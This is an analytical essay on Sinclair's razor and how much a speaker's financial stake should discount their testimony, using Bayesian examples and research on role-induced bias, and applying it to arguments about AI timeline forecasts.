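Sinclair's razor, named after the American novelist Upton Sinclair, is a rule for cases where experts can get a technology wrong because the truth would hurt their interests. Experts also sometimes simply misjudge a technology, as Tao did when he expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to remain beyond AI for years.

Sinclair was famous for *The Jungle* (1906), a novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants, and had been a socialist for most of his adult life. In 1934 he ran for governor of California as a Democrat, promising to end poverty in the state. The historian Gregory (1994) describes how the major newspapers viciously attacked him after he won the primary. He lost by 1,138,620 votes to 879,537. In his account of the campaign, he recalled telling his audiences, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..."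 By the usual account, he was talking about editors and publishers who wouldn't take his proposals seriously.

O'Toole (2017), in *It is difficult to get a man to understand something*, traced the sentence to the *San Francisco Chronicle* of 11 December 1934, five weeks after the election. Sinclair included it the next year in his book *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked* (1935). More than fifty newspapers serialized the book, so the press evidently also had an interest in selling his story.

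The idea is older than Sinclair's line. According to Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation*, the politician William Jennings Bryan wrote in 1893 that it is useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on a financial interest, and that one can only outvote him. There is no evidence that the journalist H. L. Mencken said Sinclair's line, though people often credit it to him.

### From a remark to a rule

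*Sinclair's Razor*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, generalizes the remark. Suppose the case for a claim, X, ought to convince anyone who has thought about it enough, but someone who works in a related field and knows the subject deeply still rejects it. One possible explanation is that this person is pretending not to understand X, or has sincerely come to believe that X is false, in order to keep their position and its benefits. The entry calls this a "stock hypothesis template", so it is an explanation to consider, not a proof.

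Suppose a town's well water has begun to smell odd, and a hydrologist who works for the nearby mine denies that the mine is contaminating the wells. She may be pretending, in which case she probably drinks bottled water at home, or she may have convinced herself and drink from the tap. Sinclair's sentence also covers a hydrologist who has never looked into the matter because she would rather not know, but LessWrong's version doesn't, since it applies only to people who know the subject well.

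To conclude that her salary explains her denial, we need four premises:

1. The evidence strongly supports the claim that the mine is contaminating the wells.
2. She knows that evidence and understands it.
3. Accepting the claim would cost her something she values.
4. No other explanation fits her denial as well.

It is easy to find one thing that a person would lose by changing their mind and then overlook the other incentives involved. A hydrologist working for the residents' lawyers also has a stake. The mine's hydrologist may have stakes on both sides, because she could lose her licence for certifying poisoned water as safe. Some salaries depend on understanding an unwelcome fact. An insurance analyst who refuses to believe that a river often floods will lose the insurer money.

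Other explanations for her denial can be harder to rule out. She may know that an abandoned tannery polluted the same groundwater. She may use "contaminating" to mean exceeding the legal limit, while the residents use it to mean any change. Or the mine may have hired her because she already thought mining was fairly harmless, much as people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. If she published the same opinion as a student, her salary didn't cause it, although the salary may discourage her from changing her mind.

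The best check is to ask what equally knowledgeable people with nothing at stake believe. If independent hydrologists also think the mine is innocent, there is no need to bring up her salary. If nearly all of them blame the mine but almost none of its staff do, something about working there probably accounts for the difference, though the cause could still be how the mine chooses its staff. Retired employees are useful witnesses because they have the same knowledge and no salary to lose, even if some keep a pension or old loyalties.

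### When the claim itself is in dispute

The razor starts from the premise that X is well supported, which is usually what people are arguing about. A resident might reason that the experts who deny contamination are paid to deny it, so he can ignore them. He then sees that the remaining experts all blame the mine and concludes that the case against it is so strong that only money could explain why anyone denies it. This argument is circular because he found the case strong only after dismissing the doubters as bribed.

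The mine's managers could make the same argument about the residents, saying that they hope to win damages and so can't see how weak their evidence is. The two sides can't both be right about the wells, and only evidence about the water can settle which is wrong.

Sinclair's own proposals illustrate the difficulty. He wanted the state to pay $50 a month to elderly and disabled people, an idea that Gregory says later came to look sensible. His main proposal, though, was a network of cooperative colonies for California's 700,000 unemployed. The state would take over idle factories and vacant farmland, and the colonies would trade with one another without cash. Mainstream economists thought this was unworkable, and so did orthodox socialists, who had no jobs at conservative newspapers to protect. An editor's salary could therefore plausibly explain why the editor refused to see the point of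 pensions, but it is a much weaker explanation of any doubts about the colonies, which the editor might have shared with people who had no such salary.

A precursor that O'Toole found is another warning that people with a motive to doubt a claim may still be right. In a 1922 book by the English author C. E. M. Joad, a character says that doctors can't look kindly on psychoanalysis or autosuggestion (self-treatment by repeating encouraging statements) because the success of these treatments would make doctors superfluous. Doctors did have an income to protect, but a century later neither treatment has made them superfluous, so the sceptics among them were at least partly right.

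### How much a stake weakens testimony

We can estimate how much weight the hydrologist's denial deserves without knowing why she made it. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the mine is contaminating the wells. An independent expert would deny contamination with probability 0.1 if it were real and 0.9 if it were not. The mine's expert would deny it with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.98 if it were not. These figures are invented, but they fit a case where both experts know the subject and the mine's expert has a reason to deny contamination.

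| Expert and statement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Claim's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert denies it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Independent expert accepts it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| Mine's expert denies it | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |
| Mine's expert accepts it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |

Having a stake in the answer weakens an expert's testimony but doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. The independent expert's denial would nearly settle whether the wells are contaminated. The denial from the mine's expert is barely informative, since she would probably have denied contamination either way. It still counts slightly in the mine's favour, because she is even more likely to deny contamination when the wells are clean. A resident who becomes more suspicious of the mine after hearing her denial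 is therefore drawing the wrong conclusion.

A denial can count against the speaker, but only if guilty people deny more often than innocent ones. Suppose mines with clean water often ignore questions about contamination and deny a leak only 60% of the time, while mines with a leak deny it 90% of the time. A denial would then raise the probability of contamination from 50% to 60%. The resident would need to know how often each kind of mine denies a leak, and he couldn't infer that from a motive alone.

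Weak testimony can also add up. If ten hydrologists at the mine all deny contamination, and each decides independently with the probabilities above, the chance of contamination falls to about 3%, because at least one of them would very probably have admitted a leak. This reasoning fails if the mine fires anyone who contradicts the company, since the denials are then no longer independent. In the extreme case, the ten denials amount to a single company statement and leave the probability at 42%.

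The same figures show how much the razor depends on what someone already believes. Assume that the mine's salary sometimes turns an admission into a denial and never does the reverse. If there is contamination, 70% of experts with a stake deny it, including the 10% who would have been wrong anyway. Salary therefore accounts for the other 60%. Let *p* be the probability of contamination before the hydrologist speaks. Once she has denied it, the probability that she is wrong because of her salary is

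$$\frac{0.6\,p}{0.7\,p+0.98\,(1-p)}$$

For the resident who started at 50%, this is 36%. A neighbour who had seen alarming test results and started at 95% should put it at 80%, and someone who started at 10% should put it at 6%. All three heard the same denial and know who pays her. The razor is a good explanation for the neighbour because the test results gave him separate grounds for blaming the mine, and he should show those results to the others.

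### Statements against interest

If the hydrologist admits that the mine is contaminating the wells, she is making a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker if people believe it. In the example, her admission raises the probability to 94%, slightly higher than the same statement from the independent expert would. Her statement counts for more, even though she is no better informed than he is, because she has a reason to keep quiet and would almost never admit to contamination that wasn't there.

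American courts rely on a similar idea. They generally exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement by someone who can't testify if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

The strength of an admission depends mostly on how often people in the speaker's position would make it falsely. If the hydrologist is about to join the law firm that is suing the mine, she has much less to lose. If that raises the probability of a false admission from 0.02 to 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 1.5, and the probability of contamination falls from 94% to 60%. People can also benefit from admissions that seem to hurt them. A car dealer may volunteer that the radio is unreliable so that the buyer will trust him about the engine, and a company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful may also be advertising it.

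### A motive doesn't make a claim improbable

Distrusting a speaker is not a reason to think the claim itself is far-fetched, though people often treat it as one. In an example from Arbital, a stranger says he owns an apartment in New York and offers to rent it out for $2,000 a month. He may be running a scam, but plenty of people own apartments in New York, and his wanting the money doesn't change that.

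Suppose one in 100 people in the stranger's position owns such an apartment, and 10% of owners would mention it. If nobody could gain by lying, perhaps one non-owner in 10,000 would make the same claim. The likelihood ratio would then be 1,000, and the probability that the stranger is telling the truth would be about 91%. If the chance of collecting a deposit tempts ten times as many non-owners to make the claim, the prior is still 1%, but the ratio falls to 100 and the probability to about 50%.

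The renter needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the stranger's honesty, such as a property record. He would need extraordinary evidence only if owning a New York apartment were an extraordinary claim.

### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

A speaker's motives matter less when the speaker gives reasons that other people can check. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why by comparing two pairs of speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving an argument, a listener might have 90% confidence in Barry's claim and 10% in Charles's. David and Ernie make surprising claims about physics. David argues well and Ernie argues badly, so the listener again has 90% confidence in David's claim and 10% in Ernie's.

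The listener then learns that Barry and Charles have equally good technical arguments, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. David's claim is still much more credible than Ernie's, but Barry now has little or no advantage over Charles, because knowing who made an argument adds little once the listener fully understands it.

Yudkowsky compares this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and being told that it is night shouldn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence persuades the experts.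 For a listener who has all the evidence,

$$P(\text{truth}\mid\text{argument, expert})=P(\text{truth}\mid\text{argument})$$

The post is about authority, but its reasoning also applies to motives. The hydrologist's salary affects what she says, and what she says matters to the residents only as a clue to the evidence. If she publishes all her measurements and another laboratory repeats them with the same results, her salary hardly matters.

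In practice the equation holds only approximately. Yudkowsky accepts that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and that some judgements take decades of experience. Hanson commented that the arguments people state are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually give authority too much credit when they can check part of an argument.

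Motives can also affect which evidence a speaker presents. The mine might test twenty wells and publish results from the five cleanest. Every number would be accurate, and a laboratory that retested those five wells would confirm them. A resident who knows that the mine paid for the study has good reason to ask about the other fifteen. Suspicion is most useful when it leads to a question like this, whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's character.

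The speaker's motives still matter to the many listeners who can't check the argument or wrongly believe they can. Yudkowsky gave global warming as a case where his advice doesn't apply, because there are so many observations that a layman would do even worse by checking them than by choosing an authority to trust. In 2024 another reader of *Argument Screens Off Authority* added that popular cranks often out-argue experts in front of an audience, since a single flaw can ruin an argument and laymen may not notice it. Sometimes outsiders can't see the evidence, as with the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

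### Ad hominem, Bulverism and Hanlon's razor

A circumstantial ad hominem is an attempt to refute an argument by pointing to the speaker's circumstances, as in "the mine pays her, so her analysis is wrong". Sinclair's razor instead starts from the premise that she is wrong and suggests that her pay explains why. The ad hominem is a fallacy because the analysis would be just as good or bad if someone else had written it. But if she offers only her word, it is reasonable to discount it. In the example, her denial leaves the resident 58% confident that the wells are clean, while an independent expert's denial would have left him 90% confident.

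C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" in the 1940s for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so foolish. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Ezekiel concludes that he will never need to refute anyone. According to the John Locke Foundation's *That's not an argument* (2019), Lewis was thinking of the Freudians and Marxists of his day.

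A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) asks how far Bulverism differs from ad hominem argument. The main difference is that someone making an ad hominem argument offers the speaker's motive as a reason to reject the claim, while a Bulverist assumes the claim is false. The reader also quotes Lewis's distinction between a belief's reasons and its other causes. Bulverists think their own beliefs have reasons and their opponents' beliefs have only causes.

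Sinclair's razor turns into Bulverism when nobody has established that X is true. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis accepts psychological explanations of a man's error, but only after we have shown that he is wrong. If Lewis does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank, we can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by working through the sum ourselves. That is good advice for anyone who can check the accounts, but it is less helpful to an investor who can't see them and has to decide whether to trust the accountant. Although Lewis calls it foolish to speculate about a thinker's wishes, it would be more foolish for the investor not to ask whether the accountant earns a commission.

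Hanlon's razor is the advice never to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. Sinclair's razor suggests a motive instead, but it applies only to people who understand the case for X, while Hanlon's is most useful when we don't know whether they do. If the hydrologist has never seen the latest test results, ignorance explains her denial well enough. Even if she has seen them, she may have convinced herself that they are wrong, which involves a motive but no malice.

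When her past mistakes are on record, their direction helps to separate carelessness from self-interest. A careless hydrologist should err in the mine's favour about as often as against it. If nine of her ten errors favoured the mine, that would be good evidence of bias, because the chance of at least nine doing so would be about 1% if each were equally likely to go either way. It wouldn't show that she was lying, since experiments have found self-serving beliefs even in people who were paid to be accurate.

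## How far incentives bend beliefs and forecasts

The mine's hydrologist might be lying, might have convinced herself that mining is harmless, or might have believed that before the mine hired her. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by assigning people a side at random and then rewarding them for accurate answers. Random assignment means that people can't have chosen their side because they already agreed with it, and the reward gives them a reason to report what they really think.

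### Two sides of one lawsuit

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a series of such experiments with colleagues, using a case in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony that a judge had read, and predicted how much the judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without one. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

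*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which plaintiffs and defendants drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In the first experiment, with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted awards about $14,500 higher than defendants did. The gap was 0.83 standard deviations, which is large compared with how much the students' answers varied.

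Students in a 1995 experiment probably read evidence in their own favour when they knew which side of a legal dispute they were on. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes how the students predicted the award and earned a dollar if they came within $5,000 of it. Some learned their side before reading the testimony. Others read it and made their predictions first, then learned their side just before bargaining. The pairs who had known their sides while reading settled less often. Bluffing, such as a plaintiff naming a high figure, can't explain that difference, because everyone had the same reasons to bluff once bargaining began.

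In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later found a way to remove most of the bias. They studied 49 pairs of business students and asked the members of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the rest, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. This too suggests sincere misjudgement, because a bluffer already knows the weak points of his case, so writing them down shouldn't change his answer much. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves, so someone who invokes Sinclair's razor against the other side may be overlooking their own bias.

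Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. People who had known their side while reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous. Schwardmann and colleagues put the effect on predictions at 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in the replication.

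People favour their own side even when no money is at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in class and then predict the ruling in an anonymous survey. More than 50% of those assigned to the government's side predicted a government win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the defendant's side. Students who played judges fell in between. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference.

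Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the bias persists after people have given up the role and no longer have a reason to distort their views. If that is right, Sinclair put too much emphasis on the salary. A hydrologist who spends years writing the mine's reports might come to believe them even with a guaranteed income, and an unpaid campaigner against the mine could become biased in the same way.

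### Fifteen minutes to prepare a case

Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same thing outside the laboratory. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. Organizers of such competitions randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, and the debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare without research. One motion was that the European Union's introduction of free movement was regrettable. The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Such a result would have been convenient for debaters arguing for the motion.

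Before the tournament, the two sides gave the same probability, on average, to facts that favored one of them. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated facts that helped their own side as more likely, which opened a gap of about 7 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations) between the sides. There was also a gap of about 6 points (0.23 standard deviations) in how likely they thought their side of the motion was to win in most of the other rooms. Before the debate, the debaters' side had little effect on how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

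The researchers rewarded accuracy with a chance at a cash prize. If a debater said that a fact had probability *r*, the chance of winning was

$$1-(1-r)^2 \text{ if the fact was true,}\qquad 1-r^2 \text{ if it was false.}$$

Under this rule, people do best by stating their real belief, but a small exaggeration barely lowers their chance of winning. Someone who thinks a fact is 50% likely has a 75% chance of the prize if they report 50% and a 74.5% chance if they report 57%. With a €50 prize, the exaggeration reduces their expected winnings by about 25 cents. The reward alone is therefore poor proof that people answer sincerely, and it is not very surprising that raising the prize from €5 to €50 barely changed the gap in factual beliefs.

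There is better evidence that the debaters meant what they said. Their predictions about other rooms excluded their own debate, so they weren't boasting about their own skill. On the second day of the online tournaments, after debating unrelated subjects, they answered factual questions about all the motions again, and the gap was still about 80% as large as right after the debates. The debaters had also thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't allow for having searched more on their own side.

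Hearing the other side for an hour did little to reduce debaters' bias. The gap in factual beliefs between the two sides narrowed from about 7 points to 5, which could easily be chance, though debaters finished with more arguments for the opposing side than they started with. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts, but were just as biased about which side would win.

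The debaters' beliefs moved only modestly toward the positions they had to argue. Moving someone from 50% to 57% multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because laboratory researchers pick divisive topics and journals prefer striking results.

### When persuasion pays

Debaters compete mostly for prestige, while Sinclair was talking about money. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Some knew beforehand that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. In a sample of 688, this knowledge raised their confidence by 6 percentage points, even though bluffing in the bets would only lose them money.

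In another experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues review, some of the 99 participants could earn a commission for recommending a particular investment. They were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to choose it for themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues also cite a study that found real financial advisers putting their own money into the underperforming funds that paid them commissions. An adviser who knew the funds were bad would have recommended them to clients but bought something else.

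Paying people more to say something doesn't always make them believe it more. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who received $1 for this rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who hadn't had to praise it. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who had lied for $1 had to find another reason for what they had done. The result deserves caution because each comparison involved just 40 people and nobody paid them for honest ratings, but it is still a reason not to assume that the best-paid person has the most distorted beliefs.

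### Who pays for the trial

Funding is linked to results even in published research, which is harder to bias than private opinion because other people can inspect the methods. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers comparing industry-funded drug and medical device studies with studies funded in other ways. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Cochrane rates the evidence for this as low quality.

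Sloppy methods don't seem to be responsible. Cochrane found no difference in how well industry-funded and other studies randomized their patients or followed them up, and the industry-funded studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that the people involved didn't know who got which treatment. But the conclusions of industry-funded studies agreed less often with their results. A company can also get a good result by testing its drug against a weak rival or by not publishing a disappointing trial, and a reader who checks only the published methods won't notice either.

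Odds ratios in this literature can make effects seem larger than they are. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an odds ratio of 2.9 for favourable results in trials funded only by industry, compared with trials that had mixed funding. Results were favourable in 92% of the industry-only trials and 80% of the mixed ones, so favourable results were only 1.15 times as common with industry-only funding. Both groups had some industry money, so the comparison doesn't show how industry-funded trials differ from those without it. Trials that fail may also attract fewer citations, which would make them less likely to be in the sample.

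Stock analysts can have a similar conflict of interest. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that newly listed shares rated "buy" by analysts at the bank that had brought the company to market did worse than those rated "buy" by analysts elsewhere. The bank's analysts may have been knowingly overselling a client's shares, but a bank may also tend to win the business of companies it sincerely overrates.

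### How large a discount?

Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 is not a likelihood ratio, and turning it into one takes some assumptions.

Suppose that half of all drugs in trials work, and that an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Half of all independent trials are favourable, so by Cochrane's ratio of 1.27, 63.5% of sponsored trials are. The most neutral assumption is that sponsorship turns the same share of unfavourable results into favourable ones whether or not the drug works. That share must be 27% to add 13.5 percentage points, because half of the results were unfavourable. A sponsored trial is then favourable for 85% of drugs that work and 42% of those that don't, so its favourable result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.

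| Assumption about favourable results | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trial | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Sponsorship turns 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones | 85% | 42% | 2.1 | 67% |
| Sponsorship only helps drugs that don't work | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Companies test better drugs, and results are honest | 80% | 20% | 4 | 91% |

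Under the neutral assumption, sponsorship roughly halves the likelihood ratio of a favourable result. Using the ends of Cochrane's confidence interval instead of 1.27 gives a ratio between 1.8 and 2.5. Two favourable sponsored trials would provide about as much evidence as one favourable independent trial, provided that the company didn't make the same convenient choices in both. An unfavourable sponsored trial would have a ratio of 1 to 4, the same as an independent one.

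This discount is much milder than the one in the mine example, where a stake cut the strength of the expert's denial as evidence for clean water from a ratio of 9 to 1.4. Those figures were invented, and a bare opinion is probably easier to bias than a clinical trial. But a reader who ignores every sponsored trial discards a good deal of evidence.

In the last row of the table, companies are better at picking promising drugs, so 72.5% of the drugs they test work, and honest trials produce exactly the same excess of favourable results. If that were the explanation, a drug with a favourable sponsored trial would be more likely to work than one with a favourable independent trial. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but sponsors weren't assigned at random, so some of the excess may come from companies choosing better drugs to test.

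### Believers who join the firm

People's beliefs also affect where they choose to work. Suppose that 20% of the engineers in some field expect a new technology within ten years, and that these engineers are four times as likely as their colleagues to join a company trying to build it. Half of the company's staff will then expect the technology within ten years. An outsider who compares this with the 20% in the whole field might think that salaries had swayed the staff, even though nobody changed their mind.

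Selection calls for a different discount than bias does. If an engineer joined a company because of an opinion they already held, that opinion deserves as much weight as the same one from an equally informed outsider. But the number of employees who share the opinion is weak evidence for it. If a survey finds that half the staff expect the technology soon, the result mostly reflects whom the company attracts, even if every answer is honest.

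Most evidence from working life doesn't isolate the effect of incentives on belief. Practising lawyers overrate their own side's chances, but Spamann points out that they may have chosen a side they already favoured. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, found self-serving judgements of fairness among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. But Autor notes that the negotiators may have been strategic when they said which other districts were comparable to their own. Financial advisers who bought the same bad funds they sold were probably sincere, but they may have liked such funds before they started selling them.

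In a few real-world cases, people acquire a stake almost at random. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study of squatters in Argentina, some of whom received legal title to their land almost by accident. The new owners came to favour free markets more than their neighbours who had received nothing. They hadn't received title because of their opinions, so owning the land probably changed their beliefs.

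### From lawsuits to forecasts about technology

People can also have a stake in being accurate. An engineer who keeps promising a product next year loses colleagues' trust, and a company that believes its own publicity may build a factory too early. These stakes are far larger than a €50 prize, so they may improve accuracy even though the prize didn't make debaters more accurate. But they can do so only if people learn from their mistakes. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research in which managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. Long-range forecasters also get little feedback, whereas investors and employers can reward an attractive forecast immediately.

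None of these studies measured forecasts about technology. The students predicted a ruling in a case they had just read, and most of the debaters' questions had answers that somebody could look up. The effect also varied widely between debate subjects. The two sides differed by 0.05 standard deviations on facts related to whether developing countries should invest first in new technologies, and by 0.58 on facts related to geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Estimates for single motions are imprecise, but the spread is a reason not to apply the average to another field.

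Fifteen minutes of preparation is also a poor proxy for years in a job. A career might produce a much larger bias, but there is little evidence that it does. Spamann's students who spent five days in their role were less biased than those who spent half an hour. He didn't randomize the length of time, and the five-day students also had more to read, so this is only a hint that bias doesn't simply grow with time in a role.

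If the effect on forecasts were about as large as it was on the debaters' beliefs, a stake might turn a 50% forecast into 57%, but it couldn't turn 5% into 60%. Explaining a disagreement that large by salaries alone requires assuming an effect much larger than any that these experiments measured in people's stated probabilities. Selection could produce it much more easily, since a company can hire only people who already say 60%.

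A direct test would collect dated forecasts of the same milestones from people with and without a stake, and score them once the dates had passed. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI predictions can't be used for this because it sorts forecasters by profession, not by what they stood to gain. Even a well-scored comparison wouldn't show whether the stake caused any difference. To test that, researchers would need forecasts from both people who joined the industry and people who left it, made before and after each person changed jobs.

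## Arguments from incentives in the debate over AI timelines

Nobody seems to have tracked how AI forecasters' predictions change when the forecasters join or leave the industry. People who suspect each other of bias about timelines therefore have to argue from what a speaker stands to gain. They have used this argument against believers in early AGI, sceptics, and organizations that warn of disaster.

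### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, published "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that social and financial pressures push predictions of AGI towards early dates, and that people were "being duped into believing a lie". She was struck by a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

Taylor argued in part that people asking for a large sum have to claim that their project is worth it, and that a near date helps. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, by her figure, though many people considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of a rival can also attract money. Her example was Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, which spent about $400 million on AI and achieved little of what it promised.

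She also argued that AI researchers discourage criticism. When the psychologist Gary Marcus said that deep learning couldn't reason, some replied that everybody already knew this, and others that he should propose an alternative. A rule that only people with an alternative may criticize would protect almost any exaggeration. But Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, commented that she had taken him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was, so his impatience with Marcus is unlikely to have been an attempt to protect short timelines.

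Scott Alexander replied that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay alleging a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. If so, her essay was no evidence about which way the field leaned, because someone could have written one like it whichever way it leaned. He also said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so business incentives didn't explain their views. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

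Taylor answered that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying, and perhaps not even then. She said courts let lawyers argue for either party because some cases turn out to be stronger than others. That is true, but a court hears both parties before it decides, and other readers soon sketched the case she thought nobody could make. Researchers who remembered the AI winters feared that another burst of hype would cost the field its funding, and they regarded long timelines as more respectable. One reader pointed out that a researcher could say AGI was far away but practical uses of AI would be profound, which would attract money without raising awkward questions about safety.

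Taylor's essay also relied on her judgement that the technical arguments for early AGI lacked merit, which it didn't defend. She wrote that if she had thought otherwise, she would have written a very different post or none at all. The incentives she described could explain why people believed a bad argument, but they couldn't show that the argument was bad. One commenter returned six years later to admit having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The commenter now thought AI's promoters had been right that people underrated it in 2019, whatever the promoters' incentives.

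### Do company heads' forecasts deserve any weight?

A narrower version of the argument concerns the heads of AI companies. In 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, began "The case for AGI by 2030" with forecasts from three of them. A reader called this a weak opening, saying company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give early dates, and compared them to tobacco executives discussing tobacco's safety. Todd replied that anyone who wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. He said he would give the company heads' views some weight without deferring to them completely.

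Another reader objected that carmakers also have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning subsidies. They do, but they have also seen their own prototypes. The heads of AI companies likewise see models before the public does, which should help them forecast the next year. Early access helps much less with forecasts about the 2030s, because nobody has built that decade's models yet.

Todd's reason for giving little weight to surveys of AI researchers was weaker. He said that publishing AI research and forecasting were very different skills. A reader asked why, in that case, he had quoted company heads, who aren't known for their forecasting either. Todd said that his argument didn't depend on them, but leaving them out would have made this clearer.

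The same discussion turned to what the companies were telling investors. One commenter said OpenAI projected revenue of around $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029, and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027. These figures seemed modest for companies about to build AGI, given that Microsoft already made $250 billion a year. Todd suggested that OpenAI might not expect investors to believe anything higher. Another reader asked whether OpenAI was supposed to be truthful when it implied that AGI was close and lying when it implied the opposite.

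A motive that can explain any figure doesn't help anyone decide which figure to trust. The projection for Anthropic was far too low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so two such quarters would nearly match the projection for all of 2027. Rapid sales growth doesn't prove that AGI is near, but anyone who had taken the investor figures as the companies' honest opinion would have badly underestimated their growth.

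### The doubters' salaries

Sceptics have livelihoods to protect too. If an engineer who builds AI decided that it was dangerous, she would have to leave a well-paid job or carry on with work that she thought might kill people. If she dismisses strong independent evidence of danger, Sinclair's razor offers a plausible explanation.

Financial interest explains doubts about the speed of AI progress less well than it explains doubts about the danger. An engineer with shares in an AI company gains when investors expect rapid progress, so she has a financial motive to believe that powerful AI will arrive soon and be safe. To explain why she expects slow progress, we would need some other motive, such as a reputation for caution or expertise in a method that language models are replacing.

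The computer scientist Yann LeCun has an obvious financial motive to criticize large language models. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to them, and he will find it easier to raise money if investors agree that they are a dead end. But well before 2019 he was already saying publicly that truly intelligent machines were far away, and he kept criticizing language models while Meta was spending heavily on them. His company can't have caused an opinion he already held, though it may make it harder for him to change his mind.

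Narayanan and Kapoor also have a financial stake in being right. They announced in *AI as Normal Technology* that they were expanding the paper into a book, and a sudden transformation of the economy could hurt its sales. But they also tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, so readers who suspect them of bias can compare those predictions with what happens.

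### Mechanize and MIRI

The argument became more personal after the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, published "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". They said that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relied on stories that no evidence could refute. In the book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity.

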